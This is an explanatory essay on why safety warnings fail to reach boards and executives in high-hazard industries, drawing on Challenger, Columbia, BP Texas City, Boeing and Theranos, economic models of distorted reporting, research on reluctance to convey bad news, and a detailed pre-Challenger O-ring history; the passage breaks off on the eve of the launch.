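# Boards and executives uninformed of safety risks in high-hazard industries, and what follows for AI developers

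## What it means for the top to be uninformed

In high-hazard industries, such as spaceflight, oil refining, nuclear power and commercial aviation, one failure can kill many people at once. Organizations in these industries depend heavily on internal reporting because engineers, technicians and operators see the first signs of trouble, while directors and senior executives control the budget, the schedule and the decision to stop. After several well-known disasters, investigators found that people close to the hazard had a warning that the people in charge lacked, or said they lacked. These disasters are also relevant to companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which divide the work in much the same way, since the staff who test a model seldom decide whether to release it.

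### Who sits at the top

The top of a company is its board of directors and most senior executives. Shareholders elect the board, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. Most directors have other jobs and meet a few times a year, so they rely mainly on others for what they know about the company's plants and products. Small committees of directors do much of the detailed work. An audit committee, for instance, usually oversees the accounts and internal auditors.

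Some boards also have a committee that looks at safety. The oil company BP had one before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. But according to the *Status Change Summary* on BP from the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, no BP director had designated safety duties or a background in refinery operations or process safety. Process safety means preventing rare, large releases, fires and explosions in plants that handle hazardous materials.

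Below the board are the chief executive and the heads of divisions, such as refining. Division heads are senior enough to shut down a plant, and they are also the last people who can shorten a report before the chief executive reads it.

NASA has no board of directors, so the top means the officials who make decisions about launches and missions. In 1986 these included Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, and Arnold Aldrich, who managed the space shuttle program. In 2003 the Mission Management Team, led by Linda Ham, made the decisions while a shuttle was in orbit.

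"Uninformed" here means that people at the top lacked a specific warning that someone else in the organization, or at one of its contractors, already had. The term does not cover dangers that nobody had noticed.

### The main cases

Two of the accidents happened at NASA. The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. All seven people aboard died. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the officials who decided to launch did not know the recent history of trouble with the O-rings, or that engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, still opposed the launch after their managers had given in.

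The shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas in February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A briefcase-sized piece of foam had struck it during launch (Center for Public Integrity, *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight*, 2008). Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, said afterwards that she had not known the engineers analysing the foam strike wanted pictures of the wing, though the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) noted that she had never asked them.

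The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up after the accident. Carolyn Merritt, then chairman of the CSB, said BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information about process safety (Claims Journal, *U.S. Regulator*, 2007).

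A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, alleging that the board had no mechanism for overseeing airplane safety. A judge in the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed most of the suit to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), before any trial had tested the allegations.

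Theranos, a blood-testing company founded and run by Elizabeth Holmes, harmed people through wrong test results. It eventually had to void or correct close to one million tests, according to MedCity News' *Theranos board*. Two directors, former Secretary of State George Shultz and retired Admiral Gary Roughead, testified that they had believed the company's own device, the Edison, could run every test on its menu. A senior employee reportedly said it could run only 15 of the 240.

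Theranos belongs with the other cases because patients and doctors act on blood test results, and because the court record shows unusually clearly how a board can go wrong when nearly everything it hears comes from one chief executive. A blood laboratory is not a high-hazard industry in the usual sense, since no single failure kills many people at once.

### Three routes to the top

News of a safety problem ordinarily reaches the top through line reporting. A technician tells a supervisor, who tells the site manager, and the news is passed up to the division head, the chief executive and the board. NASA had a very formal version of this. Before each shuttle launch, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates. Each part of the program then certified its readiness to the program manager, and about two weeks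 before launch the associate administrator chaired a final review. NASA completed all these steps on schedule for *Challenger*'s last flight, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper they generated.

A weakness of line reporting is that each person is partly reporting on their own work. Independent assurance is meant to make up for this by having someone other than the responsible manager check the work and report the findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sorts the people involved into three "lines", in a model it revised in July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the revision. Managers own the risk and control it day to day. Specialists in risk and similar fields advise, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal auditors take no management decisions, and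 they report to the board so that they can raise problems without undue influence.

A safety office is usually one of the specialist groups, so it sits closer to the managers than the auditors do. Both shuttle accidents show how little it may add. The Rogers Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about O-rings on the eve of *Challenger*'s launch. During *Columbia*'s flight, two safety officials heard about a possible request for military pictures of the shuttle. One of them, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, said he would defer to shuttle management. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the safety staff took no action to obtain the pictures.

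Direct employee channels, such as a phone line to the audit committee or a conversation with a director during a site visit, let a person who has seen a hazard tell the top without a manager's permission. After the 2010 Macondo well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the CSB wrote guidance for boards in offshore oil and gas that recommends routine site visits by directors. It also reprints the American offshore regulator's principle that staff should feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. That fear is hard to remove. While the space shuttle *Columbia* was in orbit, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email calling the decision not to seek pictures from outside NASA wrong and close to irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

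An independent channel carries warnings to the top without passing through the managers whose work they concern. Audit and employee hotlines are independent channels, but a safety office is one only if it can bypass the program manager.

These routes should carry more than accident reports. Large accidents are so rare that a board that hears only about them may hear nothing for ten years. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that a period without accidents does not necessarily mean all is well and may breed complacency. Companies therefore also collect reports of near misses, which are events that could have caused an accident but did not, such as a gas leak that does not ignite. The CSB guidance recommends that boards ensure the company investigates near misses and periodically assesses whether staff are willing to report them. It also recommends monthly briefings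 on process safety at board meetings, with real-time updates during an incident.

### Five ways of being uninformed, and a sixth situation

The statement that a board did not know can cover at least five different failures, and they call for different remedies.

In some organizations, nobody has the job of telling the board about safety, and the board has not asked anyone to do it. Shareholders alleged that this was true of Boeing before the first 737 MAX crash, and the judge found the allegation sufficient for the case to proceed, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). Directors can be personally liable for such a gap under Delaware company law's duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to respond to the problems it reveals.

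In other cases, a warning has a route to the top but loses force or detail, or changes its meaning, as it passes from one level to the next. This is called filtering. The Rogers Commission found that as the problems with the booster joint grew in number and severity, NASA minimized them in briefings and reports to management. Filtering need not involve bad faith. In the reviews before *Challenger*'s last flight, neither Thiokol's management nor the NASA project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center seem to have believed that the O-ring risk was critical, so a reassuring summary may well have been sincere.

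A third possibility is that the top receives accurate figures about the wrong thing. BP tracked personal safety, meaning protection from everyday injuries such as falls and cuts, and its injury rates improved. According to the review panel's statement, quoted by CBS News, the company mistook those rates for a sign that process safety was also acceptable. A refinery can have very few everyday injuries and a badly maintained pressure system, so this can happen without anyone softening or hiding anything.

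Sometimes boards and executives are given false information. James Mattis, a retired general who later became Secretary of Defense, testified that he had thought Theranos ran its tests on its own analyzers and learned only later that it relied largely on other companies' machines. KEYT's *Former Defense Secretary James Mattis invested $85,000 in Theranos* reports that a slide at his first board meeting claimed outside validation for the company's laboratory. KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial* covers his testimony at Holmes's trial that knowing about the other machines would have "tempered my enthusiasm significantly".

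Lastly, boards and executives may avoid asking. Shultz said under oath that he "didn't probe into" whether the Edison worked as advertised because he had not known of anything to look into. According to MedCity News, Theranos pointed out that none of the three directors who had given depositions claimed the company had misled him. So Theranos fits two of the descriptions, and which one fits better may differ from director to director. Another director, Dick Kovacevich, did write to ask whether the tests ran on the Edison. Holmes's reply, about moving from a laboratory "framework" to an FDA one, did not answer him.

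The sixth situation is different because leaders received the warning but did not respond adequately. The shareholders who sued Boeing alleged both kinds of failure. They said that the board had no meaningful safety reporting before the first crash, and that between the first and second crashes it ignored red flags, meaning specific signs of a serious problem that had reached it or should have. *Columbia* also partly fits this situation. During the flight, senior managers discussed by email whether a foam strike could burn a hole through the shuttle's skin. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that they were asking the right question but that little came of it.

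Merritt's "either … or" about BP leaves open whether the directors did not know about the risks or knew and failed to act. The difference matters because hotlines and auditors can inform executives who do not know about a risk, but they will not help if the chief executive has already read the warning. After an accident, executives also have an incentive to describe inaction as ignorance, because ignorance is easier to forgive.

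### A test for each case

What did the board know, and when did it know it? BusinessWeek's *BP's Board Has Questions to Answer, Too* opened with that question after the Gulf of Mexico blowout, and it is the one most people ask. The trouble is that the answer is often "nothing", which does not show where the warning stopped. It is more useful to start at the bottom and work upward with four questions:

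1. Who held the warning?
2. Whom did they tell next, and in what words?
3. Which was the last level that knew, meaning the most senior person or body that documents show to have held the warning before the accident?
4. What did the top do with whatever it had?

The exact words of a warning matter because two people can hear different warnings in one conversation. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, two Marshall managers, Judson Lovingood and Stanley Reinartz, were on the same call with Thiokol. Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay, while Reinartz, the more senior of the two, heard questions that needed looking into. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he was the one who decided not to take the matter up a level.

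Documents matter because memory is unreliable and often self-serving. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, testified that he had told "everyone" about the O-ring concerns and that the review records would confirm this. The Commission found that the records did not convey the seriousness of the concern to the top level, and that the review for the last flight did not mention it. But a telephone call or a talk in a corridor may leave no record, so someone more senior than the documents show may also have known.

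An invented example shows how the test works. A company runs six cold-storage warehouses cooled with ammonia, a toxic gas. In March a pipe at one of them leaks, and the detector fails to sound an alarm. Forty minutes later a technician smells the gas and closes a valve. Nobody is hurt, so this is a near miss. The news then travels as follows.

| Who | What they had |
|---|---|
| Technician, 4 March | Saw the leak and the dead detector |
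| Site manager, 4 March | Technician's email: "Detector dead, leak ran 40 minutes. All six sites have this model. Next time somebody walks into it." |
| Operations director, 31 March | Site's monthly report: "Minor ammonia release. Faulty detector replaced. No injuries." |
| Chief executive, 20 April | Quarterly summary: "One minor release, closed." |
| Board, 2 May | A slide showing no lost-time injuries for the third quarter in a row |

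In September a detector of the same model fails at another warehouse, and the gas kills two workers.

The technician clearly warned the site manager that the same fault could be present at all six sites. The site manager told the operations director about a leak and a repair but left out the other five sites, so the site manager was the most senior person who knew about the warning. The operations director and the chief executive had heard about the leak but not the warning. The top did nothing, and the documents it had gave it little reason to act. The board's slide also measured the wrong thing.

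Small changes to the facts would change the result. If the technician had also called a hotline to the audit committee, and the committee's June minutes had listed his message and deferred it to the autumn, the last level that knew would be a board committee, and the case would belong to the sixth situation. If the operations director had written to the chief executive in April that he had tested the detectors at all six sites, when he had tested none, she would have been uninformed because he lied to her.

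The operations director in the original version is harder to place in the table. He read that a detector had failed during a leak, and one question about the detector's model would have revealed the rest. We can't tell from the table whether he avoided asking or just had forty such reports to read that day. An investigator would want to know what he had done with earlier reports of the same kind and whether he had ever told his site managers to keep them short.

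## Why warnings weaken as they move up a hierarchy

An operations director with forty site reports to read needs them short, so someone below him has to decide what to leave out. Since the 1950s, economists and organization theorists have studied the problems this causes. They give several reasons why a warning weakens on the way up, some of which don't require anyone to be dishonest.

### A loss at every level

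The economist Gordon Tullock, who spent nine years in the American Foreign Service, compared official communication to the children's game in which players whisper a sentence down a line. According to Econlib's essay on his work, which began with *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. He also thought that where nobody can measure officials' results, supervisors promote them partly for flattery and popularity, so subordinates learn to agree with their supervisors.

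Anthony Downs, another economist, built a fuller theory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), having set out its main claims in a short paper, *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). In his theory, officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some, whom he called climbers, want power, income and prestige, while others, called conservers, want security and convenience. A climber has a reason to play down a fault in his own unit, and a conserver dislikes any news that would force a change. Downs held that all officials distort what they pass upward, and that under many common conditions the distortions add up with each level instead of cancelling out. The people at the top may then have a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

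Downs's theory covers organizations that don't sell their output on a market, such as NASA but not BP or Boeing. He allowed that a department inside a profit-making company could also qualify, and a safety department seems a fair example.

Small losses at each level of a hierarchy compound quickly. If each manager passes on 80 percent of the warnings they receive, 64 percent get through two levels and about 33 percent get through five.

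If the company adds an independent channel, such as a hotline to the audit committee, that catches half of all warnings whatever the managers do, a warning fails to reach the top only when both routes fail. The managers lose 67 percent of warnings and the hotline misses half of those, so 34 percent of all warnings are lost and the other 66 percent get through.

| Levels between the warning and the top | Managers only | Managers plus the hotline |
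|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 64% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 76% |
| 4 | 41% | 70% |
| 5 | 33% | 66% |

On these figures, the hotline gets more warnings to the top than a reorganization would. Cutting five levels to three would raise the share that arrives from 33 to 51 percent. To match the hotline without one, every manager in the five-level company would have to pass on about 92 percent of the warnings they receive. Downs reached a similar view without numbers. He wrote that duplicate channels and ways around the middle levels look inefficient, but that top officials need them to check how much the official channels distort information.

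The 80 percent figure is only an illustration. Real rates surely vary by manager and by type of warning, and the variation by type matters a great deal.

### Are the losses independent?

Multiplying the percentages is correct only if the losses are independent, meaning that passing one level doesn't change a warning's chance of passing the next. If every manager applied the same standard, any warning that passed the first would pass them all, and 80 percent of warnings would get through five levels, the same as through one.

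Real companies probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose half of all warnings are cheap to act on, and every manager passes those on. The other half would stop production, and each manager passes on only 60 percent of those that reach them. The first manager still passes on 80 percent of warnings overall. After five levels, 54 percent of all warnings arrive, compared with 33 percent if each manager independently passed on 80 percent. But only 8 percent of the warnings that would stop production arrive. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how many warnings arrive overall but overestimates how many of these do, and in a high-hazard industry these are likely to be the ones that matter.

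*Dysmemic Pressure* (2025), a preprint on how organizations come to hold false beliefs, summarises the economist Canice Prendergast's 1993 theory of "yes men", which gives a good reason to expect warnings to weaken as they move up a hierarchy. A boss who judges subordinates by personal impression will doubt the competence of one whose findings contradict his own view, or will start checking that person's reasoning. The subordinate foresees this and tilts the report toward what the boss already thinks. If checking takes a lot of time or money, the boss seldom discovers the tilt. Because the incentive comes from how the boss evaluates people, even a perfectly honest manager at one level does not remove it at the next. If managers at every level are guessing at the beliefs of the same chief executive, they will all tend to weaken the same warnings.

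The hotline's 66 percent also assumes that the hotline catches a random half of all warnings. If it catches every warning that managers would have passed on anyway, the two together deliver only 50 percent. If it mostly catches the ones managers lose, they can deliver as much as 83 percent. So a company assessing its hotline should ask whether it brings in warnings that line reporting did not, which the number of calls won't show.

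Pass rates also respond to supervision. Tullock suggested that supervisors review subordinates' work at random and without notice, since they can't watch everything. Calvo et al. studied control, which flows down the hierarchy, and asked whether losing some of it at each level limits how large a firm can grow. They found that it may if employees know when somebody is monitoring them, but that the height of the hierarchy imposes no limit if they can't tell. Their model concerns how well people work, so applying it to warnings is an analogy, but it suggests that the loss at each level need not be fixed.

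The arithmetic also wrongly treats every lost warning as a mistake. A large company generates far more concerns than a board could read, and many of them are duplicates or turn out to be wrong. Sorting them is part of a manager's job. Mises Wire, published by an institute that advocates free markets, gives the example of an American president who receives a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence staff. Following Tullock, it objects that this works only if each official along the way has a reason to pass on the best information he has. But even a staff with perfect motives would have to cut the material to two pages.

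### Conclusions without their doubts

Warnings also weaken when people condense them. *Organizations* (March and Simon 1993, first published in 1958) calls part of this process "uncertainty absorption". Someone examines evidence, draws a conclusion, and passes on only the conclusion, so the next person receives a statement that looks more certain than it was when first made.

In an invented example, a refinery inspector measures the wall of a pipe at 6 of 40 marked points and finds it sound at five and thin at one. He thinks the pipe will probably last until the next planned shutdown in two years, though he would like to measure the other 34 points. He writes a page explaining this. His unit manager reports, "Pipe fit for service until next shutdown." The plant director's monthly summary reads, "Piping inspections complete. No replacements due."

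Nobody here lied or was afraid. The unit manager reported the inspector's actual opinion, but the summary omits the word "probably" and the fact that 34 points remain unmeasured. Nothing in the summary shows the division head above the plant director that anything is missing. He could find out only by asking how many points the inspector had measured, and he has no particular reason to ask.

The earlier arithmetic counts a warning as either delivered or lost, and therefore misses the weakening in this example. The inspector's finding reached every level, so the company would score 100 percent on delivered reports. The Nautilus Institute quotes Downs on the same effect in a long chain, where many officials in turn condense a piece of information a little and the final version differs greatly in quality from the original.

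Uncertainty absorption also gives power to whoever writes the summary, because anyone who wants to dispute the conclusion needs evidence that is one or two levels down. A second channel helps only if it carries different content. An auditor adds a lot by reading the inspector's page, but nothing by receiving the same sentence, "No replacements due".

### A manager who wants a calmer board

A manager who knows the risk exactly may also deliberately word a warning to get a milder reaction than the board would choose. The standard economic model of this comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several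 ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies errors in the original proof and supplies a correct one; the theorem stands.

In a numerical version of the model, the risk at a plant lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The manager knows the risk and the board doesn't. The board wants its response to equal the risk. The manager wants the response to be 0.1 lower than the risk, perhaps because he bears more of the cost of a shutdown. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the board's response and the one that side wants.

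The manager can't credibly report the exact risk. If the board believed him, he would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.4 to get the response he prefers. A board that understood this would add the 0.1 back, so he would report 0.3, and each would keep adjusting to the other without settling on a figure.

A rough message can be credible. Suppose a manager can say only that his plant is "below the cutoff" or "above the cutoff". If the cutoff is *c*, the board responds to "below" at the middle of the lower range, *c*/2, and to "above" at the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The messages can be honest only if a manager whose plant is exactly at the cutoff has no preference between these responses. The response he wants, *c* − 0.1, must therefore be halfway between them, at (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.7.

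The two messages are "below 0.7", which produces a response of 0.35, and "above 0.7", which produces a response of 0.85. A manager who sees a risk of 0.75 would prefer a response of 0.65. That is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so he truthfully says "above", because the response to "below" would be too mild even for him.

With a difference of 0.1, the manager can send only two messages. Each range has to be 0.4 shorter than the one beneath it. Two ranges of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy this, but three would need lengths of about 0.73, 0.33 and minus 0.07, which is impossible. A smaller difference of 0.05 allows three messages, with cutoffs near 0.53 and 0.87. A difference of 0.2 allows only two and raises the cutoff to 0.9. At 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1 and the upper range disappears. From there on, the manager can say nothing that the board should believe.

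Two messages are still much better than none, reducing the board's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. But plants with risks of 0.01 and 0.69 send the same message, and the board responds to both at 0.35, about half of what the second plant needs. The second plant's message is true, so an investigator who later reviewed the records would find no false statement, even though the category was wide enough to include a serious danger.

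The model assumes that the manager can lie without penalty, but in a real company a false report may come to light later and end his career. Economists who add a penalty for lying find that it can make reports more informative. The model assumes too that the board knows exactly how far the manager's wishes differ from its own, which few boards do. It also requires a conflict of interest, which may be absent. Managers who sincerely think a risk is low, as those at Thiokol and Marshall seem to have done, have no reason to shade their reports, and would report the same to a board that shared all their goals.

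*Who Says What* (2026), a recent preprint, extends this kind of analysis to larger networks in which some people can see others' reports and some can't. Restricting access to other people's reports can give people extra reasons to distort their own, and shared goals can support more informative reporting when everyone sees the reports. Aligning managers' interests with the board's and opening up their reports therefore address different causes of failure, since a bonus tied to safety would not show the division head what the inspector wrote.

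### Reluctance to bring bad news

These theories assume that people have reasons to soften bad news. Psychologists have tested whether people soften it even when they have nothing to gain.

*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes one of the first experiments, which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published in 1970. Each of 36 people was alone with an experimenter, doing a task that was only a pretext. A second experimenter came in and said that another participant, who had not yet arrived, should call home about either good or bad news. Both experimenters left, and then an actor playing the missing participant walked in.

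Of the 36 people, 35 told the actor that there was a message. When the news was good, 82 percent also said that it was good. When it was bad, only 26 percent said so, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call. Most people with bad news therefore let the actor know that something had happened but not that it was bad. The operations director who read "Minor ammonia release" was in a similar position.

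Tesser, Rosen and a colleague ran a second version in 1972, in which the person who walked in was sometimes the one the call was about and sometimes a bystander. When it was the person concerned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When it was a bystander, 85 percent explained that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. If the same holds at work, an engineer should find it easier to tell an auditor about a defect than to tell the manager whose project it will delay, and an independent channel would pick up some of the warnings that are lost in line reporting. That is a large extrapolation from a laboratory experiment, though.

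People sometimes hold back bad news even when they will never have to meet the recipient, which suggests that they are not only trying to avoid a scene. In a field experiment reported in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979) left postcards on public transport in five European cities, as if somebody had lost them. Some carried good news for the addressee and some bad. Finders sent on more of the good news, but only when the message was important. This pattern appeared in Paris, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, but not in Madrid.

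More recently, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) examined why people are reluctant to share bad news. Dibble asked 360 American students to imagine that they had accidentally seen the exam mark that would decide whether a close friend graduated on time, and that the friend then asked about it. Among the 309 who correctly remembered how the friend had got in touch, average reluctance to tell the friend, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.44 for a failing mark and 2.27 for a passing one. Reluctance was no different whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of upsetting the friend was by far the strongest predictor of reluctance, fear of blame was a weak one, and fear of looking bad did not predict it.

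That explanation is kinder than the one Downs or Prendergast would give, but the setting favours it, because the students had no part in the exam result and a friend has no say over anyone's promotion. An engineer who reports a fault in a part he approved has more to fear, and his fear has some basis. *Shooting the messenger* (Warren, 2019) reported experiments in which people thought less of someone who brought them bad news, even when that person was clearly not responsible for it.

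There is some evidence that people treat bad news differently when passing it on is explicitly their job. In an experiment by Head and colleagues, students played middle managers who had to tell junior managers whether the company had approved their budget requests. The experimenters expected them to use memos to avoid refusing requests face to face, but the students mostly chose to deliver refusals in person. However, the sample was only 35, the news was travelling down the hierarchy rather than up, and the instructions left no room to withhold it.

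### Silence inside real organizations

Students in laboratory experiments don't risk their jobs by speaking up, so workplace research is stronger evidence of why employees stay quiet, though it is less exact. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken began much of this research with *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical paper with no new data. They argued that silence is often a property of the whole organization. In their account, senior managers who fear criticism or assume they know best tend to centralise decisions and neglect ways of hearing from employees. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

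*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), a preprint that draws on this research, also describes employees as withholding problems when they see speaking up as risky or futile. These two reasons need different remedies. Protection from retaliation addresses the risk, but it doesn't help an engineer who has safely reported the same fault three times and seen nothing done about it.

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees. Most had at some time had a concern that they did not raise with a supervisor. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would label them negatively and that this would damage relationships they valued. The study shows that silence is common, but it counts people who had ever kept quiet, while the earlier arithmetic requires the share of warnings that people withhold. An employee who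 withheld one concern in ten years counts the same as one who withholds a concern every week. Most of the concerns also did not involve major hazards.

James Detert and Amy Edmondson looked for the beliefs behind employees' silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), four studies that began with interviews in one large company and went on to surveys of working adults. They found that people took for granted unspoken rules against going over the boss's head, embarrassing the boss in public, or raising a problem without solid data or a solution, often without a bad experience to justify them. People who held such beliefs more strongly also reported more silence. However, the surveys relied on respondents' own accounts of both, and someone who has kept quiet may afterwards adopt a rule that excuses it.

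An employee who follows the rule against going over the boss's head will not call the hotline, and he is probably the same employee who didn't press the matter with his manager. That overlap would lower the combined figure from 66 percent toward 50. The rule about having solid data especially discourages early warnings, which usually consist of one odd reading and a suspicion.

Some problems never become warnings because capable staff fix them without reporting them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* cites work by Anita Tucker and Edmondson on front-line staff who solve a problem on the spot, which gets the work moving again but leaves the cause in place. A technician who replaces a dead gas detector and tells no one has done this. After people have fixed a fault many times without harm, it may no longer seem worth reporting, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.

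Writing everything down, with names and dates, would stop people from shortening it, but a lasting record of who did what may also make them less willing to give honest accounts. The same preprint raises this difficulty with its own proposal to collect staff's accounts of past failures in a form that AI systems can use. A company's records could end up complete only for harmless incidents.

Better reporting may also matter less than all of this implies. *Analysis, War, and Decision*, a study of why armies and governments fail to foresee attacks, blames these failures mainly on the psychology of leaders and much less on analysts who missed relevant data. It concludes that reorganizing analysis and communication cannot prevent them. War differs from industrial accidents because an enemy is working to mislead everyone. But in industry too, a leader who receives a warning may still find a reason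 to disbelieve it.

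## How a known fault came to seem acceptable: NASA before Challenger

NASA's managers repeatedly found reasons to accept the joint whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center objected to its design in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flew. Damage to its seals came up at headquarters several times after that, and each time the managers who described it also explained why the shuttle could keep flying.

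### The joint

Each booster was a stack of steel cases full of solid fuel. The rim of one case fitted into a slot around the rim of the next, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap, with the second as a backup for the first. Putty was supposed to keep the burning gas away from both. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which designed the joint, expected the gas to touch the rubber.

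Thiokol also expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze the joint tighter. In 1977 its engineers pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches. As the gap widened, the second ring could lose contact with the metal, leaving the joint with one seal.

Thiokol didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, signed by his branch chief in 1978 and 1979, that objected to the joint and warned of a catastrophic failure. George Hardy, who then managed the booster project, was sent a copy of the second memo. The Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

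### What the reviews heard

The Flight Readiness Review had four levels. Contractors were Level IV, and project managers such as Lawrence Mulloy, who took over the boosters in November 1982, were Level III. The program manager was Level II, and the associate administrator, in Washington, was Level I.

On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody discussed the erosion at any level of the review for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. James Beggs, the head of NASA, may still have learned of it. The Commission's notes cite a December 1981 memo to him from the associate administrator, General Abrahamson, as the source for the erosion. Beggs later said that he had had no specific concerns about the joint.

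In 1980 NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup. After tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that Ray was right about the second ring, and that December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, with no backup. NASA's rules didn't allow such a part to fly without a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at Level I, signed one in March 1983, days before the sixth flight. He told the Commission that people in the program thought the booster was "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

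Even after the reclassification, Glynn Lunney, the Level II manager who had approved the waiver, still assumed both seals would work unless the parts happened to fit together badly. Documents at Thiokol and Marshall continued to describe the joint as 1R. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said after the accident that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known the second seal was unreliable.

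The tenth flight, in February 1984, damaged two more O-rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. On that basis the Level I review in March accepted the possibility of some erosion. Hans Mark, the deputy administrator, then ordered a formal review of the joints. Thiokol was supposed to finish the work by the end of May 1984, but NASA did not get the final response until August 1985.

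Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see whether they sealed. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through them onto the rubber. The share of flights with damage to the seals in the boosters' nozzle joints rose from 12 percent to 56 percent, and then to 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew that the check was making holes, but they kept the higher pressure because it showed that the rings could seal.

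In the coldest launch before *Challenger*, in January 1985, the O-rings were at 53°F. Gas got past the primary ring in two of the joints between cases, blackening the grease behind it, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Thiokol's 18-page analysis for Marshall concluded that low temperature had made this more likely but that the condition was acceptable. By the Level I review on 21 February, the analysis had shrunk to one page that did not mention temperature.

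Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F it stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985.

In June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches and begun to erode the second ring. The Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, a first-person account by the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, describes his growing concern that the same thing could happen in a joint between cases, especially in the cold. The Level I review on 2 July covered the failed ring but attributed the failure to a leak check done at too low a pressure. Nobody pointed out that the maximum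 erosion had been calculated as only 0.070 inches, a figure Thiokol had since revised.

Mulloy now imposed a launch constraint, which meant NASA had to resolve the problem, or show it would not recur, before the next flight. He then waived it for each of the six flights between then and *Challenger*'s last. He said the constraint required him to check before each flight that the damage was still within past experience. NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Commission found that neither Arnold Aldrich at Level II nor Jesse Moore at Level I knew about this one.

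In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to list the O-ring problem as closed, though Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff listed it as closed five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was a mistake and the reason nobody raised the launch constraint in the last review.

Headquarters received its fullest account on 19 August 1985, when managers from Thiokol and Marshall presented every earlier instance of erosion. They described the lack of a good second seal in the joints between cases as "most critical" and asked for faster work on a solution. They also advised that it was safe to keep flying if the joints passed the leak check and met two other conditions.

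### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning was well below freezing, and Thiokol's engineers held a teleconference with Marshall and the launch site. Boisjoly showed a chart he had taken unchanged from the Washington briefing. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Hardy, now a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

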